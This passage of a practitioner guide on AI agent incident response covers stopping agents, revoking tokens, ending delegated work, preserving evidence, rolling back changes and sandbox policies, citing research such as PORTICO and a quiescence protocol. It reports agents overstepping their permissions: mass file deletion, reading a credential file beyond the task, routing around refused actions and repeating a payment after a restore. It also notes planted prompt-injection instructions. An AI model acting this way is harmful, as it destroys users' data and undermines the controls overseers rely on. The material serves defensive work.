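The total delay is the time needed to detect a problem, decide what to do and carry out the stop. Dividing this delay by the time between tool calls gives the number of calls the agent can still make. Suppose an agent makes one call every two seconds, a monitor detects the problem in 5 seconds, and the stop takes 35 seconds, as in Control Room's worst case. The agent makes 20 calls in those 40 seconds. If an administrator also takes ten minutes to approve the stop, it makes 320.

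| Arrangement | Total delay | Calls before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Detect in 5 seconds, suspend automatically in 1 second | 6 seconds | 3 |
| Detect in 5 seconds, stop automatically in 35 seconds | 40 seconds | 20 |
| Detect in 5 seconds, wait 10 minutes for approval, stop in 35 seconds | 640 seconds | 320 |
| Detect in 30 minutes, stop automatically in 35 seconds | 1,835 seconds | About 917 |

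A faster stop mechanism helps most when the other stages are already quick. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would save 17 or 18 calls in any of these cases, which is most of the 20 calls under the automatic arrangement but only about 5 per cent of the 320 when a person has to approve the stop. Suspending the agent automatically and asking the administrator afterwards saves far more, because the agent makes no calls during the ten minutes it takes to get an answer.

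Detection can take much longer than 5 seconds. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to have its monitoring system raise an alert within 30 minutes. An agent at the example's pace could make 900 calls in that time.

The number of calls is also a poor measure of damage, because one call can start a script that performs thousands of actions. In the alleged Claude Code incident, a program deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady rate, it would have deleted about 18,600 files during a 40-second delay. Cutting off the agent's access to its model would not have stopped the program.

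A quick stop can limit harm that builds up over many calls, such as a growing bill for the model, a series of mistaken emails or the gradual transfer of a large database. It cannot prevent harm done by a single action, such as the PocketOS deletion, a payment or the upload of a password. It also cannot prevent most of the harm from a script that finishes before anyone detects it.

Only limits set before the agent acts can prevent those losses. A sandbox can make the photo folder read-only, a narrower token can exclude deletion, and an online service can delay a deletion long enough for the user to cancel it. An approval prompt can also work, but only if the harness holds every risky action until the user answers. Five of the frameworks in Khan's tests failed to do this.

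## Withdrawing credentials and ending work the agent left running

Stopping an agent on the laptop leaves its credentials valid and the work it started elsewhere still running. Responders have to revoke those credentials and end that work separately.

Suppose Ana asks her coding agent to update the shop, and it misreads a discount rule and begins publishing wrong prices. By the time the security team stops it, it has used a GitHub token to change the shop's code, started a cloud job that rewrites product pages, and created a task on the laptop that uploads prices every night. The cloud job has started a subagent to translate the pages. It has also put a message in a queue, a waiting list of work that servers take up when they are free. All of this goes back to one request:

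```
Ana's permission to update the shop
└── coding agent on the laptop
    ├── GitHub token
    ├── scheduled task: upload prices at 02:00
    └── cloud job: rewrite product pages
        ├── subagent: translate the pages
        └── queued message: publish the new pages
```

Ending the agent's processes leaves everything listed below the agent in place. Isolating the laptop would only delay the nightly upload until someone lifted the isolation, and would not affect the cloud job.

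At a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, participants discussed how isolating a single host may not stop an agent that can reach many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST's report on the workshop, IR 8621 (November 2026), lists credential revocation and authorisation-scoped containment among the areas that need more attention. In authorisation-scoped containment, responders decide what to stop by whose permission it runs under, wherever it runs. In a talk abstract included in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that containment has to follow "authorization scope rather than network segments".

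IR 8621 summarises a discussion and NIST's plans, so it is not yet guidance that a security team can follow. NIST plans further guidance and a task group on agent monitoring and containment, but MeriTalk notes that NIST has set no deadlines.

### Revoking keys, tokens and cookies

To withdraw a credential, someone has to revoke it at the service that issued it or block it at the services that accept it. Deleting it from the laptop leaves any copies working.

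| Credential | How to revoke it | Who can usually do so | Why it may keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Delete or disable it in the issuing service's settings | The account's owner or an administrator | Some servers store a recent approval for a short time |
| OAuth refresh token | Withdraw the application's access to the account | The user, an administrator or the application | Access tokens already obtained with it may last until they expire |
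| OAuth access token | Revoke it at the issuer, if the issuer allows this | The user, an administrator or the application | Some services accept it without asking the issuer |
| Session cookie | End the session on the website's server, often with a "sign out everywhere" button | The user or an administrator | Some sites store the whole session in the cookie and keep no list of sessions to end |

An API key is a string that a program sends with each request. The service checks the key against a list, so deleting it from the list normally disables it at once. Many keys have no expiry date, so a forgotten one can work for years. Other programs may depend on the same key and will fail once it is revoked. If the agent or an attacker could be using the key now, the team should revoke it despite those failures and issue replacements afterwards.

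OAuth lets a user give an application access to an account without giving it the password. The application receives an access token, which typically lasts minutes or hours, and sends it with its requests. It often also receives a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Responders should revoke the refresh token, because whoever holds it may be able to obtain another access token after the current one expires.

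A website gives the browser a session cookie after login so that the user stays signed in. An agent that can read the browser's files may be able to copy the cookie and act as the user without the password or a second login step. Clearing the browser's cookies leaves that copy intact, and on some sites, changing the password does not end existing sessions.

The agent may have read credentials that it never used, and the issuing service would have no record of this. The team should treat every credential the agent could have accessed as exposed, unless the laptop's records show that the agent didn't read it. Parnes recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential with narrow permissions. The team can then revoke that credential without locking out the user.

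### A 60-minute token that outlasts its revocation

Many access tokens contain the user's identity, permissions and an expiry time, along with a digital signature that only the issuer can produce. A service can check the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer. This check is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but it won't detect that someone has revoked the token.

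Suppose Ana's agent holds a 60-minute token for such a service:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The issuer gives the agent an access token that expires at 11:00 |
| 10:10 | The agent passes a copy to the cloud job |
| 10:15 | The security team ends the agent on the laptop |
| 10:20 | An administrator revokes both the access token and the refresh token at the issuer |
| 10:20 to 11:00 | The service still accepts the cloud job's copy |
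| 11:00 | The copy expires, and nobody can use the refresh token to replace it |

The cloud job can keep using the token for 40 minutes after it is revoked at 10:20. At one request every two seconds, it could send 1,200 requests in that time. A service that checked each token with the issuer would refuse the first request after 10:20.

A company can shorten the time a token keeps working after it is revoked by issuing tokens that expire sooner. A five-minute token could work for at most five minutes after revocation, but the application would have to request twelve an hour. The trade site NHIMG calls the combination of short-lived access tokens and centrally revocable refresh tokens "often the most practical compromise", provided that someone watches for misuse of the refresh tokens. For sensitive actions, it also suggests checking each request with the issuer, which adds delay and makes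 the service depend on the issuer being available.

If none of this is in place when the incident happens, the administrator can block the user's account at the service. As a last resort, the issuer can replace its signing key and have the services reject the old one. That cancels every token signed with the old key, so it logs out many uninvolved people.

NIST and CISA published final guidance on protecting such tokens in September 2026. It describes how an issuer can send revocation notices to the services that accept its tokens. But Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that the guidance acknowledges a token cannot always be revoked everywhere when services can validate it on their own. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) adds that cloud providers and their customers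 have to coordinate revocation, among other tasks. A company should therefore find out before an incident which of its services check for revocation, and how often.

Delays in revoking credentials that barely matter for people can matter for agents. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about programming interfaces, says that during a 30-second delay a person might manage two or three meaningful actions, while an agent could make hundreds of tool calls. An agent making one call every two seconds would make only 15, so the larger figure assumes a faster agent or several subagents at once. The blog approves of a target that 99 per cent of revocations affecting privileged changes take effect within five seconds in all of a company's own regions. It also warns that revocation covering 99 per cent of services is a failure if the missing service handles payments.

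### Checking that everything under one authorisation has stopped

Even if every service rejected Ana's tokens at once, the queued message could still publish the new pages, because the queue has already accepted it and the server that processes it may never check the token again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case. The controlling program receives confirmation that a task has been cancelled, revokes the token and detects that the local process has exited, but a remote worker still completes the action from a message already in its queue.

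Zhu and Wang call an original grant of permission, such as Ana's, a root. They define root-scoped quiescence as the state in which one root can no longer cause any new protected action, meaning one that a service carries out only with authorisation. Work under other roots may continue, which matters because roots can share branches of the tree. Ana's colleague Ben, who runs the French version of the shop, might have separately authorised the same translation. Killing the subagent would then interrupt his legitimate work, but leaving it alone would let it carry on under the permission the team is trying to withdraw.

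Their protocol works as follows:

1. **Retire the root.** A central ledger marks Ana's permission as retired and refuses to issue or extend anything under it. It also fixes the list of services to check and of messages already sent between them.
2. **Find what depends on it.** The ledger records which permission each task, credential and message is using. If Ben's permission alone covers the translation, the ledger can move the subagent to it after a fresh authorisation check, for the same remaining work and nothing more. If the translation needs both permissions, it has to stop.
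3. **Put up a fence at each service.** From a definite point in its own log, each service refuses every action that relies on Ana's retired permission. It lists the actions that it accepted before that point.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message between services has a unique number. The records must show that a known recipient accepted it, that a fence refused it, or that it expired.
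5. **Collect signed statements.** Each service reports its fence, any work still open and the messages that it sent and received.
6. **Combine the statements.** A verifier declares the root quiescent only if the statements cover every listed service and agree with each other. If it finds live work, the answer is "not quiescent". If evidence is missing, the answer is "indeterminate", however long the team waits.

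Messages in transit need a separate step because two services can each correctly report an empty queue while a message is moving between them.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with a small program in which a worker schedules an action, acknowledges an order to cancel it, and then attempts it anyway.

| Measures taken | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, and the root retired | 1 | Accepted |
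| Cancellation, the root retired, and a fence | 2 | Refused |
| Root retired and a fence, after a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Root retired and a fence, with a second process holding outdated records | 1 | Refused |

The comparison shows that the fence stops an action already under way, while retiring the root only prevents new permissions. These runs were among 17 cases, all of which produced the expected result. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation.

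The results support the logic of the protocol, but they are limited evidence of how it would work in practice. Everything ran locally, the actions were harmless entries in a file, and no real cloud provider or code repository was involved. The guarantee also depends on complete lists of services and a fence at every one of them. If a service has neither a fence nor a way to inspect its pending work, the verdict remains "indeterminate". A security team can still use the rule about missing evidence: a cancellation message, an ended process and a revoked token, even together, do not prove that the work has stopped.

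### PORTICO's temporary permissions

Responders have less to revoke if the agent has already lost the permissions it no longer needs. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *Lingering Authority* that coding agents often keep access for a whole task when they need it for only one part. His system, PORTICO, sits between the model and its tools and withdraws temporary permissions when the subtask that needed them ends.

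In his main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file of a program and carry it over to a second file that converts data for storage or transmission:

1. A written contract lets the agent use the first file and its test from the start. It may request the second file, but it may never read the packaging notes.
2. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO compares the request with the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for this file, this use and this period.
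3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it closes the permission and removes the handle from the agent's list of options.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses the call before the tool runs.

Only a trusted event, such as a test that PORTICO itself ran or a decision by an authenticated person, can keep a permission open or reopen it. The agent cannot do either by claiming that it needs more time.

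Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks and made the same decisions until PORTICO withdrew the permissions. PORTICO then rejected all 10 attempts to reuse an old permission, while the comparison system rejected none. In a separate test of outdated write permissions, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden changes and the comparison system allowed them all.

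The comparison system could not withdraw permissions, so it could not block the reuses. The result shows that PORTICO's withdrawal works, but it does not measure how often agents misuse old permissions in ordinary work. Another small experiment suggests that what the agent can see also affects its behaviour. Over four tasks, the agent proposed 84 forbidden actions when it could see a broad list of possible requests and 67 when it saw PORTICO's narrower list, and both versions blocked all of them.

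PORTICO assumes that every tool call passes through it and that its catalogue correctly identifies the files and effects each call involves. Identifying these is difficult for shell commands, and PORTICO refuses those it cannot classify unless someone approves them. The contract also has to be correct, because PORTICO will enforce any mistaken permissions in it. Finally, PORTICO has to process calls one at a time or check the handle again immediately before the action. Otherwise, a call it approved just before the permission closed can still go through.

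Closing a permission does not erase what the agent has already read. If the agent read a file containing a cloud token, the token stays in the conversation, and a copy of it would work outside PORTICO until someone revoked it at the cloud provider.

### The order of work for Ana's agent

To end all the work an agent left running, responders need a list of everything it started. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends keeping this list while the agent works, storing it out of the agent's reach, and recording the permissions that each delegated or scheduled task uses. Lu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, wrote the advice for environments where developers test AI agents, but her procedure for coordinated shutdown also suits a laptop. Without the list, responders have to use process records and service logs to work out what the agent started, and may have to stop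 unrelated work to be safe.

For Ana's agent, a reasonable order is:

1. **Suspend the agent and its child processes.** This stops new tool calls and preserves the evidence in memory. Lu describes one exception: a program may start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Suspending the agent would cut off that signal too, so if the records show such a program, the team has to disable it first.
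2. **Disable the scheduled task.** This takes seconds on the laptop, and the task could otherwise restart the agent or upload more wrong prices. The team should save a copy of its settings and look for other ways to restart the work, such as start-up entries and instructions that the agent saved for later sessions.
3. **Confirm that someone can control the cloud job.** If the agent's own credential is the only one that can cancel the job, revoking it too early would leave the job running with nobody able to reach it. A cloud administrator should have access through a separate account.
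4. **Revoke the GitHub token.** Ana can delete it in her GitHub settings. If she is unavailable, an administrator can usually withdraw its access to the company's repositories, although it may remain valid for her personal ones. The team should note the token's name or identifier first in order to find its activity in the logs.
5. **Hold the queue, then cancel the cloud job.** Pausing the queue keeps the message from publishing the pages. Cancelling the job before its subagent prevents it from starting a replacement. If Ben also depends on the subagent, the administrator should remove Ana's work from it and leave it running.
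6. **Revoke the job's cloud credentials.** Some providers let an administrator refuse all requests from sessions that began before a chosen time, which works much like Zhu and Wang's fence at that one provider.
7. **Revoke the other credentials that the agent could read.** The team should start with those that can delete data, spend money or create new credentials.

Several people can do these steps at the same time, and the order should change if one piece of work the agent left running is doing more damage than the others. For example, if the cloud job is overwriting product pages every second, the administrator should cancel it before anyone looks for start-up entries.

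Revoking the GitHub token does not remove what the agent created with it. The agent may have added an SSH key that gives separate access to the code, or an automated workflow that runs on GitHub's servers with its own credentials. Someone has to look for these in the repository's settings and recent changes and disable each one.

Lu recommends that an independent verifier then check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. For Ana's agent, the verifier would confirm that GitHub rejects the old token, the cloud provider lists no related jobs, and the queue no longer holds the message. The team should keep watching until the longest-lived access token has expired, and check after 02:00 that no upload took place. If a service cannot show whether work is pending, the shutdown remains unconfirmed for that service.

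### What nobody can recall

Shutdown affects only what the company or its providers still control. According to Lu, it cannot necessarily undo, for example, the release of information that an agent has sent outside or a change the agent has made in another organisation's system. Zhu and Wang exclude the same things from their guarantee. A quiescent root can cause no further protected actions, but actions that a service accepted before its fence was in place remain in effect.

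Revoking leaked credentials makes the copies useless, but there is no equivalent for a leaked customer list, contract or medical record. The company can ask the recipient to delete the data but cannot verify that no copy remains. An email is equally hard to take back once it has reached another company's server, and a payment may be recoverable only if the bank or the recipient agrees.

Software published by an agent can keep spreading after the agent stops. Parnes lists a security vendor and 14 other systems as victims of recent AI incidents because they installed a malicious package from PyPI, a public library of Python software. Removing such a package from PyPI prevents new installations, but the owner of each affected computer still has to find and remove the installed copy.

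If Ana's agent has changed a supplier's records, her company's administrators have no authority to reverse the change or read the supplier's logs. They can tell the supplier which account the agent used, when it acted and what it sent, so the supplier can block that account and look for other changes. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop wanted contracts to settle such matters in advance, including who must notify whom and what evidence each side must provide.

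## Investigating, undoing damage and returning the agent to work

Once the agent and the work it started have stopped, responders have to find out what happened, repair the damage and decide whether the agent may run again. They should copy the evidence first, because repairs often overwrite it.

### What to save, and in what order

Some evidence exists only while a program is open, and some lasts for months. The table lists evidence in the order it usually disappears, though an automatic update or a hurried repair can change that order.

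| Evidence | What it can reveal | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Process memory | The latest part of the conversation, tokens in use, unsaved commands | Ending the program or restarting the laptop |
| Conversation and tool history | What the agent read, requested and received | A clean-up by the user, the harness or the agent |
| Model and harness version | Which software was making the decisions | An automatic update |
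| Configuration | The permissions, connected tools and standing instructions in force | The first attempt to fix the problem |
| File changes | What the agent altered, and when | The user's continued work, or a restore |
| Logs of outside services | Which requests took effect elsewhere | The service's retention limit, often 90 days |

The history should include tool calls that the harness or sandbox refused. The October 2026 key practices list these among the evidence to keep, according to National Law Review. For instance, refused attempts to open credential files can show what the agent was looking for before it got past the restrictions.

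SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* adds a record of authority, which shows who started the agent and which other agents it passed work to. It suggests that a company test its team before any incident by picking a credential that an agent is using and seeing whether the team can trace it to a person within two minutes.

Most systems do not expose the model's reasoning, so SC Media recommends assembling a decision trace, which lists what the agent had available at each step, what it chose and what result it got. If the product displays a summary of that reasoning, investigators can use it to supplement the trace, but its accuracy is unverified.

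The team should restrict access to the copies, because a copy of the agent's memory may contain working tokens and the user's private messages.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the behaviour

An agent may well behave differently when given the same prompt again, which makes it hard to test an explanation by rerunning the prompt. A language model normally picks each word partly at random. Setting its "temperature" to zero makes it pick the most likely word every time, but the output can still vary, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence*. Graphics processors round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers. A tiny difference can decide between two almost equally likely words, and that choice affects everything the model writes afterwards.

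An incident can also be hard to reproduce because the agent's surroundings have changed. Someone may have edited the web page it read, the provider may have updated the model, or the agent may have deleted a file that had confused it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the difficulty of reproducing incidents came up at NIST's May workshop.

A clean rerun is weak evidence that the agent is safe. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 20, ten reruns will all be clean about 60 per cent of the time. The recorded tool calls are more useful because investigators can follow them without the model repeating the mistake.

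### Undoing file changes

Many users who lose files to an agent do not get them back. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases of actual or demonstrated harm where the outcome was known, the damage was unrecoverable in 40 per cent, took substantial effort to repair in 29 per cent and was easy to repair in 31 per cent. People are probably more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses may be lower.

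Developers usually undo damage with version control. Git can restore any file to its last committed version, but it has no copy of work that the user never committed. It also leaves out files that the user told it to ignore, which often include large files and files holding passwords. It doesn't cover anything outside the project folder either, and 42 per cent of the harmful cases reached beyond that folder. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete too.

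Some harnesses take their own snapshots. Cline, a coding agent that works inside an editor, saves the project's files after each edit or terminal command. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, can save them before an edit or a command that it recognises as destructive. *Safe to Resume* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such snapshots differ in what they leave out. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 snapshots per project and skips files over 10 MB, while Cline sets no limit on the number of snapshots. Neither restores files outside the chosen folder. Some file systems can snapshot a whole disk, but rolling one back may also discard whatever the user has done since.

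A copy-on-write layer leaves nothing to restore, because the agent never changes the original files. When the agent modifies a file, the layer makes a copy and applies the changes there. When the agent deletes a file, the layer hides it from the agent without deleting the original. The user can later apply the changes to the real files or discard them. Sandlock, a Linux sandbox, has such a layer and can also keep the changes for investigators to inspect.

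Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS on the same principle. It covers every file the agent can reach, and the agent cannot accept its own changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but those changes were still pending the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less.

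The protection ends when the user accepts the changes, so it does little for a user who accepts them without reading them. A layer also cannot undo the exposure of a password that the agent has read.

### Forty changed files, three of them elsewhere

Ana asks her agent to give the shop's products new codes. The agent changes 40 files before the security team stops it for assigning the same code to different products. Thirty-seven of the files are in the project folder, inside a copy-on-write layer. The other three are price lists in an online document service, which the agent edited through its API.

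| Files | Restored by discarding the layer | What else someone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 37 project files | All 37 | Nothing |
| 2 price lists that nobody has edited since | None | Restore the earlier versions in the document service |
| 1 price list that Ben has edited since | None | Remove the agent's changes by hand and keep Ben's |

The layer can automatically restore 37 of the 40 files. It cannot restore the price lists because the agent changed them by sending web requests, and Wang and Zheng state that Sandlock captures changes to files but not effects on the network. They suggest holding outgoing requests until the user accepts the agent's work. That would work better for messages and uploads than for requests whose answers the agent needs before it can continue.

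Discarding the layer straight away would leave the shop's pages with the old codes and the price lists with the new ones. Wu and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of rollback, because each part may match some earlier moment even though the parts never existed together. The team should therefore copy the layer as evidence, use the document service's log to find every edit made with the agent's token, and pause the shop's price updates while restoring the price lists and the project files. It should also check whether any program had already acted on the price lists, for example by sending quotes to customers.

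The conversation can also stop matching the files. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. If Ana restores only the files, the conversation still records that the agent changed the codes and tested the result, so the agent may skip both steps next time. She should restore the files and the task history to the same point or start a new session.

### How the cause decides the remedy

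After a malfunction, the agent needs narrower permissions or a different task. Ana could give it read-only access to the price lists, or have it propose a table of new codes for her to check before anything changes. Adding a sentence to its instructions is less reliable. In 28 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harness had dropped the user's instruction while condensing a long session, so a better model would not have received it either.

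If the cause was a prompt injection, the team has to remove or block the page, file or message that contained the hidden instruction. It then has to search the agent's stored memory, including notes saved for later sessions, project instruction files and any add-ons the agent installed. Restoring a session saved after the agent read the page would bring the instruction back. Other agents may have read the same page, so the team should search their histories for its address and wording. Parnes also recommends looking for notes the agent left for other agents.

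A rogue action raises doubts about every agent that runs the same model with the same settings. The October practices call for investigating and pausing similar agents, and Clubic reports that whether to suspend their training or testing depends on how serious the incident was. The office equivalent is to withdraw that model or configuration from all laptops, through managed settings or the gateway, until the company has strengthened its controls. Reverting to an earlier model may let people keep working. If the agent went rogue only with automatic approval switched on, withdrawing that setting may be enough.

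One incident is weak evidence about a model, and withdrawing the model across the company is disruptive. Withdrawal is easiest to justify if the agent's action was serious and the controls on the other laptops would not have stopped it. If the records don't establish the cause, the team should apply the remedy for each cause it has not ruled out. Starting a new session with empty memory and narrower permissions is an easy first step.

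### Who approves the return, and what they test

Under the October practices, an organisation should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, as The Vanguard USA reports. The document is mainly for laboratories, so an office has to adapt this and several other recovery practices.

| Practice | Use in an office |
|---|---|
| Senior leaders accept the risk | Carries over for company-wide decisions. For one laptop, the security lead and the manager responsible for the agent can sign |
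| Preserve the model's weights, the numbers that define it | Does not carry over to a hosted model. The company can record the version and ask the provider to keep its records |
| Rebuild from verified copies | Carries over for the harness, its tools and the sandbox policy |
| Check the controls before restarting | Carries over |
| Replay the incident | Carries over, using the recorded tool calls |
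| Avoid retraining that reinforces the behaviour or hides it | Matters only to a company that trains its own models |
| Document the decision and the remaining risk | Carries over |

Whoever signs should see test results, since a control that failed during the incident may still be broken. These tests need no misbehaving agent:

- **Monitors:** run a harmless imitation of the forbidden action, such as opening a decoy file, and confirm that the alert reaches the security team.
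- **Logs:** find the same action in the copy of the log that the agent cannot alter, with the right session attached.
- **Network allowlist:** from a command that the agent's harness starts, try one permitted address and one unlisted address.
- **Shutdown controls:** stop the agent while it is running a harmless script, and check that the script also ends and that the agent does not relaunch.
- **Permissions:** try the action that caused the damage, using test data and the agent's new credential.

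The team should then replay the recorded tool calls from the incident against the new controls, in a copy of the environment with fake credentials and no route to real systems. The replay should include variations, such as a different command that deletes the same file, because a rule written for the exact sequence might miss a different one. Parnes advises companies to do this even if the vendor says it has fixed the model, and to review every permission again before switching the agent back on.

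OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the staged return of a model built for long tasks after failures during limited internal use. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use, though this is the developer's own assessment.

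An office agent could first work on a test project with invented data. It could then return to one laptop, where a person approves every change, and later run with normal permissions for a small group before the company restores it for everyone. Each stage needs a minimum number of runs and a named person who can halt the return.

Clean runs give only limited reassurance. If 300 independent runs produce no failure, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. It would need about 70,000 clean runs to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 23,500, the rate of serious incidents in Anthropic's evaluation review. When failures are rare, the decision to return the agent to work has to depend mainly on whether the controls would contain the next one.

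### Resuming after a false isolation

An agent that did nothing wrong should not have to go through all of this. If an analyst can explain the alarm from the records, the agent can return without a staged release:

1. The analyst writes down the harmless explanation, such as a planned conversion of ten thousand images.
2. Someone checks at the outside service whether the last action before the stop took effect.
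3. The team restores network and model access and replaces any credential that it revoked or that expired in the meantime.
4. If the team only suspended the agent, it lets the same process continue. If it ended the agent, it loads a saved state in which the files and the conversation match.
5. The team corrects the trigger, preferably with an exception for that kind of task and not a looser limit for every agent.

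The second step matters because a restored agent may have no record of its latest actions. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B. In ten trials, they returned the agent to a point just before a payment that had already gone through, and it paid again every time. The bank recognised duplicates by their reference numbers, but the agent generated a new number for each attempt. In ten runs without a restore, the agent never paid twice.

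Researchers have proposed a program that would record every irreversible action and, when a restored agent tries to repeat one, return the original result without carrying out the action again. They have not yet built it. Until such a program exists, the user can tell the agent which actions are already complete before it continues.

Saved state can make the technical part of returning an agent to work very fast. *DeltaBox* (2026), a research system that saves a sandbox's files and process memory together, restored a saved state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. Each save took about 11 milliseconds and ran while the agent was waiting for the model. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's conversation and environment together, and lets the agent keep information from its earlier attempts. After a false isolation, this information could include why the agent was interrupted and which actions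 it had already completed.

Even a perfect copy of the agent's state may be out of date. Ana may have edited a file during the pause, or an employee on the agent's mailing list may have left the company. The agent should reread anything that could have changed before acting on it.

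## What isolation costs the work agents do

Isolating agents slows their work and makes more work for people, even when no alarm goes off. Sandboxes use processor time, policies block files that a task needs, and users stop to answer approval prompts. Someone also has to write the policies and investigate the alarms. These burdens differ greatly in size, and computing time, which researchers measure most precisely, is among the smallest.

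### Computing overhead

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as reading files or querying a map service. It often runs on the user's laptop with all the user's permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) puts each server in its own Docker container, where it can use only the files, network addresses and settings that its policy lists and the user approves.

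They measured the added delay on a MacBook Pro and on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. First they launched five MCP servers with and without the container, five times each, and timed how long each took to become ready, excluding download and installation. Then they ran four common operations 1,000 times each: reading a setting, reading a file, writing a file and fetching text from a web address.

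| Added delay | MacBook Pro | Debian |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one server | 89 to 321 milliseconds | 181 to 433 milliseconds |
| One operation, on average | 0.6 milliseconds | 0.29 milliseconds |

The start-up ranges come from subtracting the paper's individual timings, and are slightly wider than the ranges in its text. The user would hardly notice the delay, because a harness usually starts a server once and keeps it running for the whole session. The delay can still be large relative to the normal start-up time. A small map server took 237 milliseconds to start on the Mac instead of 79.

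The test did not time an agent completing whole tasks or report memory use, which could matter more on a laptop running several containers. Still, the result fits the small delays that Sandlock and Airlock added. Stronger separation generally requires more overhead. According to IlSoftware.it, microVMs need more resources and management than process containers.

### Writing the policies

A policy takes far longer to write than to enforce. Two of the AgentBound researchers read the code and documentation for 48 of the MCP servers in their collection and wrote policies by hand. Each wrote 24 policies in eight hours, or one every 20 minutes. These policies list only general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, so someone still has to name the specific folders and sites when the server runs. If the folders change from run to run, the user has to approve them each time.

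Bühler and colleagues also had language models write the policies. Generating two sets for 296 servers cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per policy. The generated policies made the same choice as the handwritten ones for 787 of 816 capabilities, and 28 of the 48 policies matched completely.

Most of the remaining errors would interfere with legitimate work. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the generated policy left out a capability that the researcher had included. AgentBound blocks whatever a policy does not list, so a server could fail at a task until someone found the omission.

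The researchers also asked the developers of 96 servers to check the generated policies. Seventy-one did not reply, 17 accepted the policy, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9 per cent is therefore based on the 21 that gave a clear verdict. Generated policies look like a good first draft, but a person who knows the tool has to review each one, and review it again when an update changes what the tool does.

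### Tasks that lack a permission

In small experiments, restricting an agent has done little harm to its work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent's permissions, and under all three the agents completed most of the actions their tasks required. PORTICO, which withdraws permissions during a task, completed the same tasks as a version that never withdrew them.

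Such experiments probably understate the problem, because the researchers know in advance which actions each task requires, while people in an office seldom do. A policy for a coding agent may work for weeks, then block a necessary action the first time someone asks the agent to prepare a release.

A refusal can also take more time than the refused action would have. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try a different approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit. The user then has to check the agent's work more closely, and the company pays for the extra calls to the model.

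### Learning and permissive modes

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) has three modes that help developers find missing permissions before users run into them. Clubic describes them as follows:

| Mode | Action outside the policy | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Blocked | No report |
| Learning | Blocked | Each refused attempt, in a JSON report |
| Permissive | Allowed, unless another Windows protection stops it | Each attempt that the policy would have refused |

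The reports are available only for process containers on Windows, so developers who use a Mac or another type of container have to find the gaps some other way.

Learning mode is safer, but it may reveal the gaps one at a time. If the agent cannot open a settings file, it may never reach the step that needs a temporary folder, so the developer will discover the second gap only after fixing the first. Permissive mode can record everything in one run, but the policy does not protect the laptop during that run, so the developer should use fake data and credentials.

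Suppose a developer is fitting a policy to the agent that Ana uses on the shop's website, and a permissive run records four attempts:

| Recorded attempt | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a temporary folder | Allow | The test program needs it |
| Read the company's logo folder | Allow reading only | The pages use the logos, and the agent has no need to change them |
| Search all of Ana's documents | Keep blocked | The agent wanted one text, which Ana can copy into the project |
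| Read a file holding a cloud token | Keep blocked | Nothing in the task requires the token |

Allowing all four would be a mistake, even though it is the quickest way to finish the policy, because the report lists what the agent tried to do, which may be more than the task required. At PocketOS, a permissive run would have recorded the agent opening an unrelated file and finding the token there. A developer who approved the whole record would have given the agent standing permission to repeat its worst decision. Approving a whole record could also permit actions that the agent attempted because of an instruction an attacker had planted in a web page.

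A recording also contains only the tasks someone ran. If the developer records one ordinary week, the policy will lack whatever the agent needs for month-end reports. A reasonable sequence is to record a varied set of tasks in permissive mode, approve the entries one by one, run learning mode for a while with a few real users, and then switch to enforcement. Someone has to stay available afterwards to add what the recordings missed.

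### SideKernel and the reasons people avoid sandboxes

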